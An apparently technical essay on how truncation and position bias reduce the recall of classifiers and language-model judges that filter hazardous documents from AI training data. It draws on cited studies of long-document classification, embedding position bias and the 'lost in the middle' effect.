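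There is good evidence that a document's opening is enough to identify its topic. Lin (2009), in *Is searching full text more effective than searching abstracts?*, describes a tool at the US National Library of Medicine that suggests subject headings for papers from their titles and abstracts. Its developers extended it to full texts, but they had to tune it heavily and choose sections carefully to get a modest improvement. One of them judged that this was probably not worth the effort.

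Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, reached a similar conclusion with current language models. Their system summarizes what is known about each human gene from abstracts alone. In a test on 100 genes, they also gave it the full texts they could obtain, which covered only 46% of the papers. With full texts, the system extracted 16% more findings but used about 15 times as many tokens in the reading step, and another model judged the summaries to be no better. They recommend abstracts for broad summaries like these but acknowledge that methods and results may be critical for more specific questions. Whether someone could carry out a procedure from a paper is one of those more specific questions.

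The argument for reading only the opening is fairly strong for specialized papers, because a paper devoted to a dangerous subject normally mentions that subject in its title and abstract, wherever the journal prints the methods. However, this approach reduces precision. Papers on detection, treatment or policy can have much the same topical words in their openings, and a filter that processes only the opening will tend to treat them all alike, whether or not operational detail follows. A developer willing to filter out a whole field of research may accept this.

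Even if models learn little from the original text, the unread detail could still matter, because a procedure that the filter missed could become easier to learn if a developer rewrites the text after filtering it. Qin and colleagues found that raw scientific text barely improved their models' test scores, which they attribute to its dense style and unstated reasoning. When they used language models to clean the text and spell out the missing steps, the average score rose by 1.36 points.

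The argument from topic is much weaker for documents that cover many subjects. The title and abstract of a broad manual, or of a thesis with one sensitive chapter, describe the whole document and may not mention the hazardous part because it is so small. Compilations are even harder to classify from their openings, which may describe only the event or series the papers came from. Compilations are also common. Of the 14.5 million articles that Westergaard and colleagues processed, about 1.9 million were in files that they could not separate into single articles or that overlapped with other files, often because a PDF held an entire conference proceedings. A volume of 20 average papers has about 163,000 tokens. An 8,192-token window would cover only the title page, the table of contents and part of the first paper, so a hazardous paper further back could affect the score only through its title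 in the table of contents.

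## How much accuracy is lost by reading only the opening?

A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens of a document cannot distinguish a harmless thesis from a hazardous one that begins with the same 512 tokens. This limits recall, however good the model is. The limit depends on how often the opening reveals the hazard. Researchers have measured the effect of truncation mostly on other labels, such as legal topics and medical diagnoses.

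### The limit on recall

Some hazardous documents have a revealing opening, which contains either the hazardous passage or a reliable sign of it, such as a title that names the procedure. The rest have an ordinary opening, which looks like the start of a harmless document. Let *s* be the share of hazardous documents with revealing openings, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of hazardous documents with ordinary openings that it flags anyway. Then

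recall = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

Suppose 40% of hazardous documents have revealing openings, and a classifier that reads only the opening catches 90% of these and misses the rest. Its recall is 36%. Even a perfect model reading only the opening would reach just 40%. A much weaker classifier that read every page would have higher recall even if it caught only half of the hazardous documents.

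The developer can raise *f* by lowering the threshold, but the filter would then discard more harmless documents. Ordinary openings look the same whether or not hazardous text follows, so the classifier flags harmless documents with such openings at the same rate, *f*. Raising recall from 36% to 50% would require an *f* of 23%, so the filter would also discard 23% of the harmless documents with ordinary openings.

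Real openings don't divide this neatly, since many contain a weak hint that a classifier can detect with a lower threshold. No one appears to have measured *s* for hazardous documents, but it is probably high for specialized papers and low for compilations and broad manuals.

### The same documents with different labels

The most useful recent experiment is on court opinions. In *Polish ModernBERT*, Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Polish encoders with the same architecture and size, one with a 512-token window and the other with an 8,192-token window. They tested each pair on US Supreme Court opinions translated into Polish, most over 4,000 tokens long. The encoders had to predict which of 11 areas of law a case concerned and, separately, whether the decision was liberal or conservative.

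For the smaller pair of encoders, the longer window raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.5% on the area of law and from 70.7% to 77.8% on the direction of the decision. This removed a tenth of the errors about the area of law and nearly a quarter of the errors about the direction. The larger pair gained 2.0 and 6.8 points, respectively.

The two tasks differed only in the label. The 512-token encoder read about 9% of an average opinion, which was nearly enough to identify the case's subject but much less adequate for predicting which way the court leaned.

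They designed another task to depend on distant passages. They put a short claim in front of a plot summary, and the encoder had to decide whether the summary supported it. The evidence was usually in the second half. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 90.2% with the longer window, even though a typical input was only 871 tokens long.

The 8,192-token encoders also had extra training on long documents, so the window was not the only difference. On 25 other tasks, mostly with short texts, the smaller encoder's average score was 0.4 points higher and the larger one's was practically unchanged. The extra training did not make them much better in general, so most of the gain on long documents probably came from reading more of each document.

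Truncation can have little effect on topic classification. Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Limits*, sorted laws, speeches and news articles in five languages into 21 policy topics. They trained Longformer with windows of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and found no significant difference in performance on texts of at least 512 tokens. They suggest that the first 512 tokens are often enough to identify the topic. However, about 83% of the texts had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about bills of several hundred pages.

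### Medical records, court cases and news

Earlier experiments show a similar split. *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Darkner and colleagues, 2022) compared encoders that read 512 tokens with models that read up to 4,096. In one task, the models read an intensive-care patient's discharge summary and chose from a list of 50 the diagnoses and procedures that applied. The test summaries averaged 2,737 tokens. F1 was 56.1 out of 100 when only the first 512 tokens were read and 68.2 for Longformer, one of the 4,096-token models. About one point of that gap may come from an added component that weighs the text separately for each label.

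Patients had about six of the 50 labels on average, and a single line in the summary may be the only evidence for a label. If that line comes after the 512th token, the encoder has to infer the label from the earlier text.

The researchers also used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the task was to identify which rights the applicant said a state had violated. F1 rose from 73.5 to 81.0 with the longer window. Perełkiewicz and colleagues found a similar gain of 6.6 points on Polish translations of cases from the same court, so truncation still lowers scores with newer encoders.

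Dai and colleagues classified newsgroup posts into 20 topics with 86.1% accuracy using 512 tokens and 86.3% using 4,096. The posts averaged 551 tokens, so the shorter limit left out little text. On news articles labeled as politically extreme or not, Longformer led by 97.9% to 92.9%. But the test set had only 65 articles, so the gap is about three articles, and the researchers advise against drawing practical conclusions from it.

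Average accuracy can hide the loss from truncation when most documents are short. *Attention over pre-trained Sentence Embeddings for Long Document Classification* (Abdaoui and Dutta, 2023) reported separate results for documents above and below 512 tokens. On film reviews, an encoder limited to 512 tokens classified 95.2% correctly overall, and Longformer classified 95.6% correctly. Only 14% of the reviews were longer than 512 tokens. On those, the truncating encoder's accuracy was 93.0% and Longformer's was 95.4%, so the truncating encoder made about 50% more errors.

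The two models were equally accurate on the shorter reviews, which both could read in full, so truncation is the most likely reason for the gap on the longer ones. When the task was to identify the topic of news articles and newsgroup posts, the models were also about equal on short documents, but Longformer led on long ones by 2.2 points for news and 1.1 for newsgroups.

A model with a longer window can still score lower. In *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, Park, Vyas and Shah (2022) found that BERT, reading 512 tokens, scored 73.1 when classifying European Union laws by subject, while Longformer scored 54.5. Longformer read everything that BERT did and more, so its lower score must be due to the model or its training.

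The first two sections of these laws contain most of the relevant information. When the researchers reversed the order of the sections, BERT's score fell by 2.6 points, to 70.5. Nearly half of the laws fit entirely in BERT's window, so the fall was probably larger among the longer ones.

Their hardest test for BERT used documents more like a conference volume. Each joined summaries of two books, and the task was to identify the genres of both. These documents averaged 1,149 tokens, and the second book often began near the end of BERT's window or beyond it. BERT scored 52.2, the lowest of the six methods, and Longformer scored 57.8. Adding up to 512 tokens of randomly chosen sentences from the document to the opening raised BERT's score to 56.6, which closed most of the gap with Longformer.

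### Head, tail or both

Truncation can keep the start of a document (head-only), the end (tail-only), or some of each (head-plus-tail). A common head-plus-tail version for a 512-token encoder keeps the first 128 tokens and the last 384, minus two positions for special tokens. Hugging Face used a similar rule for FinePDFs but kept more text, with a full window from each end.

Early work with BERT favored head-plus-tail truncation, but not all later tests support this. *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024) cut documents to 70 tokens in several ways and found that keeping the opening worked best, with an F1 of 0.778 compared with 0.786 for the full text. The paper attributes the difference from earlier work to the type of document or how much text was cut.

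Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2024), in *Team Unibuc*, built a detector of machine-written text and also found that using only the opening worked best. They tried the end, both ends together, and two methods that split the text into chunks, but they give no scores for these. A machine's style probably runs through the whole text, which would explain why the opening was enough, but not why it beat the end.

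Their detector was still least accurate on texts of 500 to 1,500 tokens, which they attribute to the 512-token window. The window can explain only part of this, because accuracy rose again on longer texts, even though the detector read a smaller share of them.

Reading the end of a document seems to help more when the document is longer. *Text Guide* (2021) sorted website text into topics, using three collections with progressively longer texts. For ALBERT, a compact encoder, adding the end of each text changed the score by no more than 0.003 on the two collections of shorter texts and raised it from 0.759 to 0.772 on the collection of longest texts.

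A simple model that counted the words in the whole text scored 0.799 on that last collection, although it scored slightly below ALBERT on the shortest texts. A stronger encoder than ALBERT might still have outperformed it. Even so, the result supports using a full-text word search as a first stage, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because a crude method applied to the whole text can beat a more sophisticated one limited to the opening.

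Dai and colleagues tested two more ways to spend 512 tokens. One was to choose them at random. The other was to choose the most informative ones according to TF-IDF, a formula that favors words frequent in one document but rare in others. The results on their two collections of long documents were:

| Text that the model read | Medical records (F1) | Court cases (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 56.1 | 73.5 |
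| 512 random tokens | 51.1 | 79.0 |
| 512 most informative tokens | 55.2 | 72.4 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens, Longformer | 68.2 | 81.0 |

Using random tokens instead of the opening recovered nearly three-quarters of the loss on court cases, perhaps because the facts of a case often begin with the applicant's background. Random tokens did worse than the opening on medical records. Choosing informative words did no better than the opening on either kind of document. A selection method that works on one kind of document may therefore not work on another, and none of these tests used hazardous documents.

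### Why the loss varies so much

*DocBERT* (2019) concluded that any truncation harms classification, by an amount that depends on the dataset. Sebők and colleagues' result suggests that the harm can be too small to detect. Much of the variation can be explained by the number of clues to the label in a document.

Suppose a document contains *m* separate clues, any of which would be enough, scattered at random. If the classifier's coverage is *r*, the chance that at least one clue falls within the window is

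1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*.

A 512-token window covers 3% of a 17,000-token PDF, so it has a 3% chance of including a lone clue to the document's class and about a 95% chance of including at least one of 100 clues. A document about court procedure or pharmacology has hundreds of clues to its topic, and a writer's style is visible in almost every paragraph, but a single set of instructions may be the only clue that a document is hazardous.

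In real documents, the topic usually comes early and procedures come later. The formula, which assumes that clues are scattered at random, therefore underestimates a truncating classifier's accuracy on topic labels and overestimates it on procedures.

The measured gains from a longer window roughly follow this pattern. The scores below are a mixture of accuracy and F1, so small differences between rows mean little:

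| Label | Study | First 512 tokens | Longer window | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of long newsgroup posts | Abdaoui and Dutta | 83.2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| Area of law | Perełkiewicz and colleagues | 82.8 | 84.5 | 2 |
| Topic of long news articles | Abdaoui and Dutta | 85.8 | 88.0 | 2 |
| Verdict of long film reviews | Abdaoui and Dutta | 93.0 | 95.4 | 2 |
| Genres of two joined books | Park and colleagues | 52.2 | 57.8 | 6 |
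| Truth of a claim about a plot | Perełkiewicz and colleagues | 83.7 | 90.2 | 7 |
| Direction of a court decision | Perełkiewicz and colleagues | 70.7 | 77.8 | 7 |
| Rights allegedly violated | Dai and colleagues | 73.5 | 81.0 | 8 |
| Diagnoses and procedures | Dai and colleagues | 56.1 | 68.2 | 12 |

A hazard filter that removes everything on a dangerous subject classifies documents by topic, so it belongs near the top of this table. Detecting usable instructions, whatever the document's subject, is more like finding a diagnosis in a patient's record.

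The loss could be well above 12 points for theses and manuals. The court opinions, the longest documents in the table, average about 5,500 tokens, which is shorter than the average scientific paper and about a sixteenth of the length of a 200-page thesis.

### The nearest case to a hazard filter

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) describe HarmFormer, a filter for harmful web pages that they built at Microsoft. It is a Longformer trained on about a quarter of a million pages. It detects five kinds of harm, including hate, sexual content, self-harm and illegal activity, and is meant to distinguish pages that promote harm from those that only discuss it. HarmFormer does not specifically target weapons knowledge, but it is relevant here because it filters training data and its developers tested the same model with two window lengths.

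HarmFormer had a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.83 with 512 tokens of input, and 0.88, 0.81 and 0.85 with 1,024. With the longer input, it found two more of every 100 harmful pages but still missed 19.

The recall of 0.79 suggests that roughly four-fifths of the harmful pages revealed their harmful content in the opening. This is plausible for the web, because a page that sells drugs or hosts pornography usually makes that clear at once. Assuming the same share for a technical manual would be risky.

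Page length also limits what the experiment can show. Mendu and colleagues don't report the length of their pages, but an average ClueWeb22 page has 1,352 tokens of main text, so going from 512 to 1,024 tokens raises coverage from 38% to 76%. For a 90,000-token thesis, the same change raises coverage from 0.6% to 1.1%. The two-point gain comes from reading most of a short document instead of about the first third, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a filter loses by skipping 99% of a long one.

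Mendu and colleagues report no test above 1,024 tokens, although Longformer's window is longer, so the two-point gain does not measure the full loss from truncation, even for web pages. The scores also measure agreement with GPT-4 Omni, the language model that labeled both the training and the test pages. On 491 pages labeled by human experts, GPT-4 Omni had a recall of 0.79.

### When the teacher reads more than the student

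When a large model labels the training examples for a smaller one, as Llama 3 did for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. If the teacher reads the full document and the student reads only the opening, many labels will not match the text the student learns from.

Suppose 1,000 theses have similar, ordinary openings, and 20 of them contain a hazardous procedure in a late chapter. The teacher reads everything and labels those 20 correctly. The student sees only the openings, and nothing in them distinguishes the 20 labeled "hazardous" from the rest. The best the student can do is score every thesis at about 0.02, the share that is hazardous. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps all 1,000 theses, and with a threshold of 0.01, it removes them all.

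With enough training, the student may also memorize the 20 openings or learn an accidental feature, such as a university name that appears in several of them. Its score on the training data will improve, but on new documents it will miss hazardous theses from elsewhere and flag harmless ones from that university.

Errors in the other direction make the student rely less on useful clues. If a paper has an alarming title but is only about policy, the teacher labels it harmless. The student receives the title without the discussion that follows, so it learns to give such titles less weight.

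HarmFormer may have had a mild form of this problem. Mendu and colleagues do not mention truncating the GPT-4 Omni judge's input. If the judge was given whole pages, some of the gain at 1,024 tokens could have come from training HarmFormer on text closer to the judge's input.

One remedy is to show the teacher only the text the student will read. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a teacher that labeled about 97,000 prompts truncated to 512 tokens. This makes the labels consistent with the input, but it does not raise the limit on recall, because the student learns only whether the opening is hazardous.

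If the test labels also come from truncated text, a hazardous passage on page 60 counts as neither a success nor a failure, so measured recall can be high even if the filter misses every such passage. The project labeled its test set independently of its teacher.

Truncation can also distort a test in the opposite direction. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), small models learned to summarize articles, and their summaries at first seemed to become less faithful to the source. Much of the apparent decline disappeared when the summaries were graded against the full articles instead of their openings. The earlier grading had presumably counted correct details from later in the articles as invented.

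Even with correct labels, the length of the training documents affects accuracy. Sebők and colleagues trained the same 512-token encoder on three hand-labeled sets of equal size and tested it on long texts. F1 was 0.69 after training on short texts alone, 0.75 after training on long ones and 0.76 after training on a mixture. The opening of a long document evidently differs from a complete short document. A hazard classifier trained mostly on abstracts and short web pages could therefore do worse on theses than its limited window alone would explain. Adding the openings of long documents to its training set might recover part of that loss.

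## Do models with long windows notice a passage in the middle?

A document that fits in the window doesn't need to be truncated, but a classifier can still give too little weight to a short hazardous passage in it. Encoders compress all of their input into one vector, a list of numbers used to compute the score, while language-model judges read the document and write an answer.

### How encoders afford a long window

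In each layer of an encoder, attention updates every token's representation with information from other tokens. Longformer and ModernBERT save computation by making most of this attention local, so that it uses only neighboring tokens. The rest is global and spans the whole input.

In Longformer, each token takes information from the 512 tokens around it, so a 4,096-token document needs about 2.1 million comparisons per layer instead of the 16.8 million needed with full attention. A few chosen tokens have global attention, so they take information from every other token in every layer. Classification usually uses only one, a special token at the start of the input, and the model computes the document's score from that token's final representation.

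ModernBERT uses global attention in every third layer and local attention, spanning 128 tokens, in the others. For an 8,192-token document, a local layer makes about a million comparisons between tokens and a global layer 67 million, so the model makes roughly a third as many as it would with global attention in every layer.

Both designs let a model use the middle of a document. Longformer's special token can attend to the middle as directly as to the opening, and in ModernBERT's global layers any token can attend to any other. The Polish encoders did better with a longer window when the evidence came late, which shows that this can work in practice, at least in fairly short inputs.

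### One vector for thousands of tokens

Pooling, which reduces all the token representations to one vector, can dilute a short passage. If the model pools by averaging, a 200-token passage supplies 39% of the average in a 512-token input but only 2.4% in an 8,192-token input.

Another common method uses the special token at the start, which can pay more attention to some tokens than to others. If a passage has *m* of the input's *n* tokens, and each of them gets *w* times as much attention as a token elsewhere, the passage's share of the attention is

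*mw* / (*mw* + *n* − *m*).

If each token in the 200-token passage has 10 times the weight of an ordinary token (*w* = 10), the passage gets 87% of the attention in a 512-token input and 20% in an 8,192-token input. To get half of the attention, its tokens need 1.6 times the ordinary weight in the short input and 40 times in the long one.

Real encoders are more complicated, because attention acts over many layers and each token's representation already reflects its surroundings. Still, the formula shows that a hazard classifier can overcome dilution if training teaches it to concentrate on hazardous text, and that it has to concentrate much more strongly in a long input. The very low threshold that O'Brien and colleagues chose for their ModernBERT classifier probably helps, because even a weak signal is enough to remove a document.

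### Embedding models mostly favor the beginning

Most of the evidence on how position affects pooled vectors comes from research on search engines. Many search engines use an embedding model to turn each text into a single vector, called an embedding, and then find documents whose embeddings are close to the query's. Some embedding models are encoders, and others are adapted language models. An encoder-based hazard classifier computes its score from the same kind of vector.

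In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) took 1,130 queries with a known relevant passage in a document. They moved that passage to ten positions and left the rest of the document unchanged. Their model, which had a 2,048-token window, found the documents more easily when the passage came at the very start. It did worse than with the original documents when the passage was anywhere else, including the end. A much larger model, with seven billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

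In training, the model first learned to fill in missing words, and after this stage it was about equally accurate in every part of a document. The preference for the beginning appeared in the next stage, when the model learned to give similar embeddings to two excerpts from the same document. Further training on search data strengthened this preference. In that data, the relevant passage usually comes early, at a median of 746 characters into the document.

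*Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) describes this preference in eight models, regardless of how they represent token order.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, ran a test that resembles a conference volume. They joined three or more Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens into one document, tried different orders, and compared the document's embedding with the embedding of each article alone. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. With three articles, two encoders with 8,192-token windows gave these averages:

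| Model and language | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| jina-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The articles rotated through the positions, so differences in their content cannot explain the gaps. In German, both models' embeddings mostly represented the first article. The effect was much weaker for mGTE in English, so the effect of position on a filter may vary by language.

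mGTE pools with the special token at the start, which attended most to roughly the first 128 tokens of text. This partly explains the bias. jina-v3 instead averages all tokens equally, so the bias must arise before that final step. The researchers found that when the model read the articles as part of a longer document, the representations of later articles changed more than that of the first.

They reduced the bias in mGTE without retraining it by dividing the input into blocks of, for example, 128 tokens and giving each block the same total attention. This makes sense for a search engine that should represent every article equally, but it could make dilution worse in a hazard classifier. An 8,192-token input has 64 blocks, so a block with hazardous text would get about 1.6% of the special token's attention, however alarming the text was.

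### The effect grows with length but depends on training

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, separated the effect of position from that of length. They tested ten embedding models on questions in ten languages, each answered by a known passage, and grouped the documents by length. Within each group, they compared the ranking score, a measure of how high the right document came in the search results, for 20 positions of the passage. They summarized the differences as

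position sensitivity = 1 − (lowest score / highest score).

A sensitivity of 0 means that position made no difference. The average sensitivity was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for those of 1,536 to 2,048 tokens. A sensitivity of 0.41 means that the score at the worst position was 41% below the score at the best. Because sensitivity is a worst-case measure, chance variation among the 20 positions also raises it.

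Apart from the effect of position, the models also did worse on longer documents. The ten models' average ranking score fell from 69 out of 100 in the shortest group to 41 in the longest. Two of the largest drops were in models whose developers had trained them mainly on short texts. The longest documents in this test were about a quarter as long as an average cleaned scientific paper.

Most of the models favored the beginning, but NV-Embed-v2 favored the end, and its sensitivity reached 0.81. The sensitivity of llama-embed-nemotron-8b stayed at 0.22 or below in every group. Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between sensitivity and a model's size, attention type or pooling method, and suggest that training data may matter more.

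Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested that idea directly. They trained four versions of each of eight models, including BERT, Longformer and two sizes of ModernBERT, on about 41,000 examples. The first version saw relevant text only in the first third of each document, the second only in the middle third, and the third only in the last third. The fourth was trained on an even mixture of all three positions.

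All eight models came to favor the position where the relevant text appeared in their training data. When the relevant text was at the beginning, the larger ModernBERT scored 0.78 after training on beginnings and 0.48 after training on endings. When it was at the end, the same two versions scored 0.45 and 0.74. The version trained on the even mixture had a position sensitivity of 0.12, compared with 0.31 to 0.43 for the other three, and the highest average score of the four. The even mixture also reduced Longformer's sensitivity, from as much as 0.33 to 0.14.

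This result probably carries over to hazard classifiers. If most hazardous documents in the training set reveal the hazard in their opening, as specialized papers tend to, the classifier will learn to rely on the opening. A developer could counter this by adding documents whose hazardous passages are in the middle or at the end. These documents would need labels based on their full text.

Embedding models may still make the problem look worse than it is for hazard classifiers. A search engine's embedding must preserve something of every subject in the document because it has to work for any query, whereas a hazard classifier needs to preserve only signs of hazard and can learn to discard everything else. Measuring how well it does this in an 8,000-token input would require experiments with hazardous passages at known positions, which none of these studies included.

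### Lost in the middle

Language-model judges don't have to compress the document into one vector before they answer, but they can still overlook text. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. The researchers gave the models each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. An input with 20 passages had about 3,000 tokens.

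For comparison, they also asked the questions with no passages at all and with only the passage that contained the answer. The percentages of correct answers for three of the models were:

| Place of the answer among 20 passages | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.5 |
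| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| No passages | 56.1 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Only the passage with the answer | 88.3 | 76.1 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the answer was near the start or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. With the answer in the tenth passage, it did slightly worse than with no passages at all. Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 with longer windows performed almost identically to the originals on inputs that fit both.

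The U was deeper for some models than for others. Claude-1.3 lost only about four points between its best and worst positions, and LongChat-13B recovered very little at the end. The 19 passages without the answer hurt Claude-1.3 more than position did, lowering its accuracy by 16 points even when the answer was in the best place. These passages were hard to ignore because a search system had chosen them for their relevance to the question. A harmless chapter on the same subject as a hazardous procedure might distract a judge in a similar way.

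Later tests with longer inputs did not always find a U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally recalled facts near the end best, and in long inputs they often recalled facts from the middle better than facts from the start.

### Why position matters at all

One proposed cause is causal attention, which most current language models use. Each token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the earlier a passage appears, the more tokens it can influence.

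Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the consequences for an untrained model, in which each token pays equal attention to itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the last token has taken equal amounts of information from every position. In the second layer, it takes information from tokens that have already absorbed earlier text, so the opening counts many times over. If *x* is a token's position as a fraction of the input's length, its influence on the last token after *H* layers is proportional to

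(ln(1/*x*))^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!.

For two layers, this is 4.6 for a token 1% of the way through, 0.69 for one halfway and 0.01 for one at 99%.

That formula favors only the beginning. The end gets its advantage from residual connections, which carry each token's representation forward to the next layer alongside the information from attention, giving the last token a direct route to the output. Together, the two mechanisms produce a U-shaped curve before training starts. Chowdhury found this curve in an untrained 24-layer model. A trained version of the same model still had a broad U, with extra peaks where one document ended and another began.

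Influence here means how much a small change at one position would alter the last token's representation. It does not measure accuracy, and Chowdhury does not claim that training can never overcome the bias.

Position encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens, may also contribute. The common rotary method made no difference to Chowdhury's U in an untrained model, but Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that an encoding that favors nearby tokens shifts influence toward the end. Their theory combines this effect with causal attention and residual connections, and its predictions closely matched measurements for 30 pairs of trained models and datasets. The result is often a U, though they do not claim it always is. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*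 (2026) gives further conditions that a model must meet for the middle to have the least influence.

Causal attention cannot be the whole explanation, since many encoders favor the beginning without it. Experiments by Yu and colleagues show that training data can create a preference for any position, at least in embedding models. Liu and colleagues tested models before and after the training stage that teaches them to follow instructions, and found a U-shaped pattern both times. The pattern also varied with model size. The smallest Llama 2 model they tested favored only the end, while the two larger ones favored both ends.

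A developer therefore cannot infer a judge's weak spot from its architecture and has to measure it with the intended prompt and documents.

### Harmful sentences among harmless ones

Detecting harm is a different task from answering a question. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, studied detection with three small open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Maini and colleagues also used a Qwen2.5-7B model to judge training data.

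The researchers took sentences from three collections of social media posts and online comments, labeled for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. Inputs had 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens, and between 5% and 50% of the text was harmful. The researchers ran each setting 128 times with different random samples.

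First, they gave the models one sentence at a time. The results, as recall and precision in percent, were:

| Model | Hate speech | Offensive language | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 89 / 48 | 89 / 43 | 98 / 28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 71 / 59 | 77 / 55 | 94 / 47 |
| Mistral | 90 / 49 | 84 / 48 | 97 / 29 |

The models caught most harmful sentences but also flagged many harmless ones. LLaMA-3 had lower recall on the longer inputs than on single sentences, but it apparently estimated the amount of harmful content better, since the number of sentences it flagged was closer to the true number. On the shorter of these inputs, its precision could also be higher.

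To measure dilution, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. Recall fell for all three models, and precision also fell for LLaMA-3. Mistral was slightly more stable as the input grew, while Qwen2.5 had better recall in short inputs.

A related experiment fixed the input length and varied how much of the text was harmful. Recall and precision both rose with the harmful share, so the models did worst when only 5% of the text was harmful. The experiment also tested Qwen2.5 and Mistral on inputs of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, and the same pattern held.

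The position test used 1,500-token inputs in which a quarter of the content was harmful, with all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third. LLaMA-3 detected them best at the beginning, less well in the middle and worst at the end, so its performance did not follow a U-shaped curve. Qwen2.5 followed the same order. Mistral was also weakest at the end, but on offensive language and toxicity it did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning.

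Sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can attend, probably does not explain Mistral's result, although the researchers suggest it might. Mistral's developer had dropped the feature by the version the researchers tested, and its original span of 4,096 tokens would have covered the whole input.

The decline in recall with dilution is the more important finding for a hazard filter, and real documents can be far more diluted than these inputs. Two hazardous pages in a 200-page thesis make up 1% of the text, while the lowest share in the experiment was 5%. In the position test, harmful sentences filled three-quarters of the third of the input in which they appeared.

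Other features of the experiment limit how far the results apply:

- The sentences came in random order, with no argument or narrative to connect them. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that this could make the task easier, because the model doesn't have to follow a coherent text. It also removes context that might help a judge recognize a hazardous procedure.
- Insults and slurs are often recognizable from a single sentence. Technical hazards may become clear only over several paragraphs.
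- The models had to list every harmful sentence, whereas a document filter needs to catch only one. If a judge caught each of ten harmful sentences with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, it would miss all ten only once in about a thousand documents.
- Every input contained some harmful sentences. The experiment therefore gives no false-alarm rate for entirely harmless documents, which make up most of a training corpus.

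### Newer and larger models

The position effect may be weaker in more capable models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found little sign that the safety behavior of recent models depended on position, but they measured refusal, not detection of hazardous text.

None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026. Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped curve in models from 2023, and the decline appeared in models with seven or eight billion parameters, so both results are poor evidence of whether the leading models still have a weak spot in the middle.

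The results for small models still matter for filtering, because cost gives developers a reason to use small judges or encoders trained on a large model's labels. If the large model misses passages in the middle of long documents, some of its labels will be wrong, and the encoder will learn from them.

### Retrieving a named fact and noticing a hazard

Even a perfect score on a typical long-context test would not show that a judge can find hazardous passages. In many of these tests, the model must answer a question about a fact placed in a long text. The question specifies what to look for, often in words that also appear near the answer.

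Liu and colleagues' simplest test shows how much it helps to put the request before the text as well as after it. They gave models a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. When the request came only after the list, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer window got as few as 45.6% right at the worst position. When the request came both before and after the list, the same model got every answer right. With causal attention, a model processes each part of the text using only what came before it, so the request can affect how the model processes the list only if it comes first.

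The same change hardly helped when the models had to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. Matching a code requires only recognizing identical characters, while answering a question requires working out which of several relevant passages contains the answer. Putting a judge's instructions before the document is therefore sensible, but the judge may still miss things.

Research on search engines also shows the benefit of knowing the target. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compared embedding models, which process a document without seeing the query, with rerankers, which read the query and the document together. The passages had 500 to 1,024 words, and the scores are out of 100:

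| Method | Answer in first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model (bge-m3) | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| Reranker (bge-reranker-v2-m3) | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 |

The reranker could compare every part of the document with the query, so position made almost no difference. Position also had little effect on keyword search because, like the word search O'Brien and colleagues used, it ignores where a word appears.

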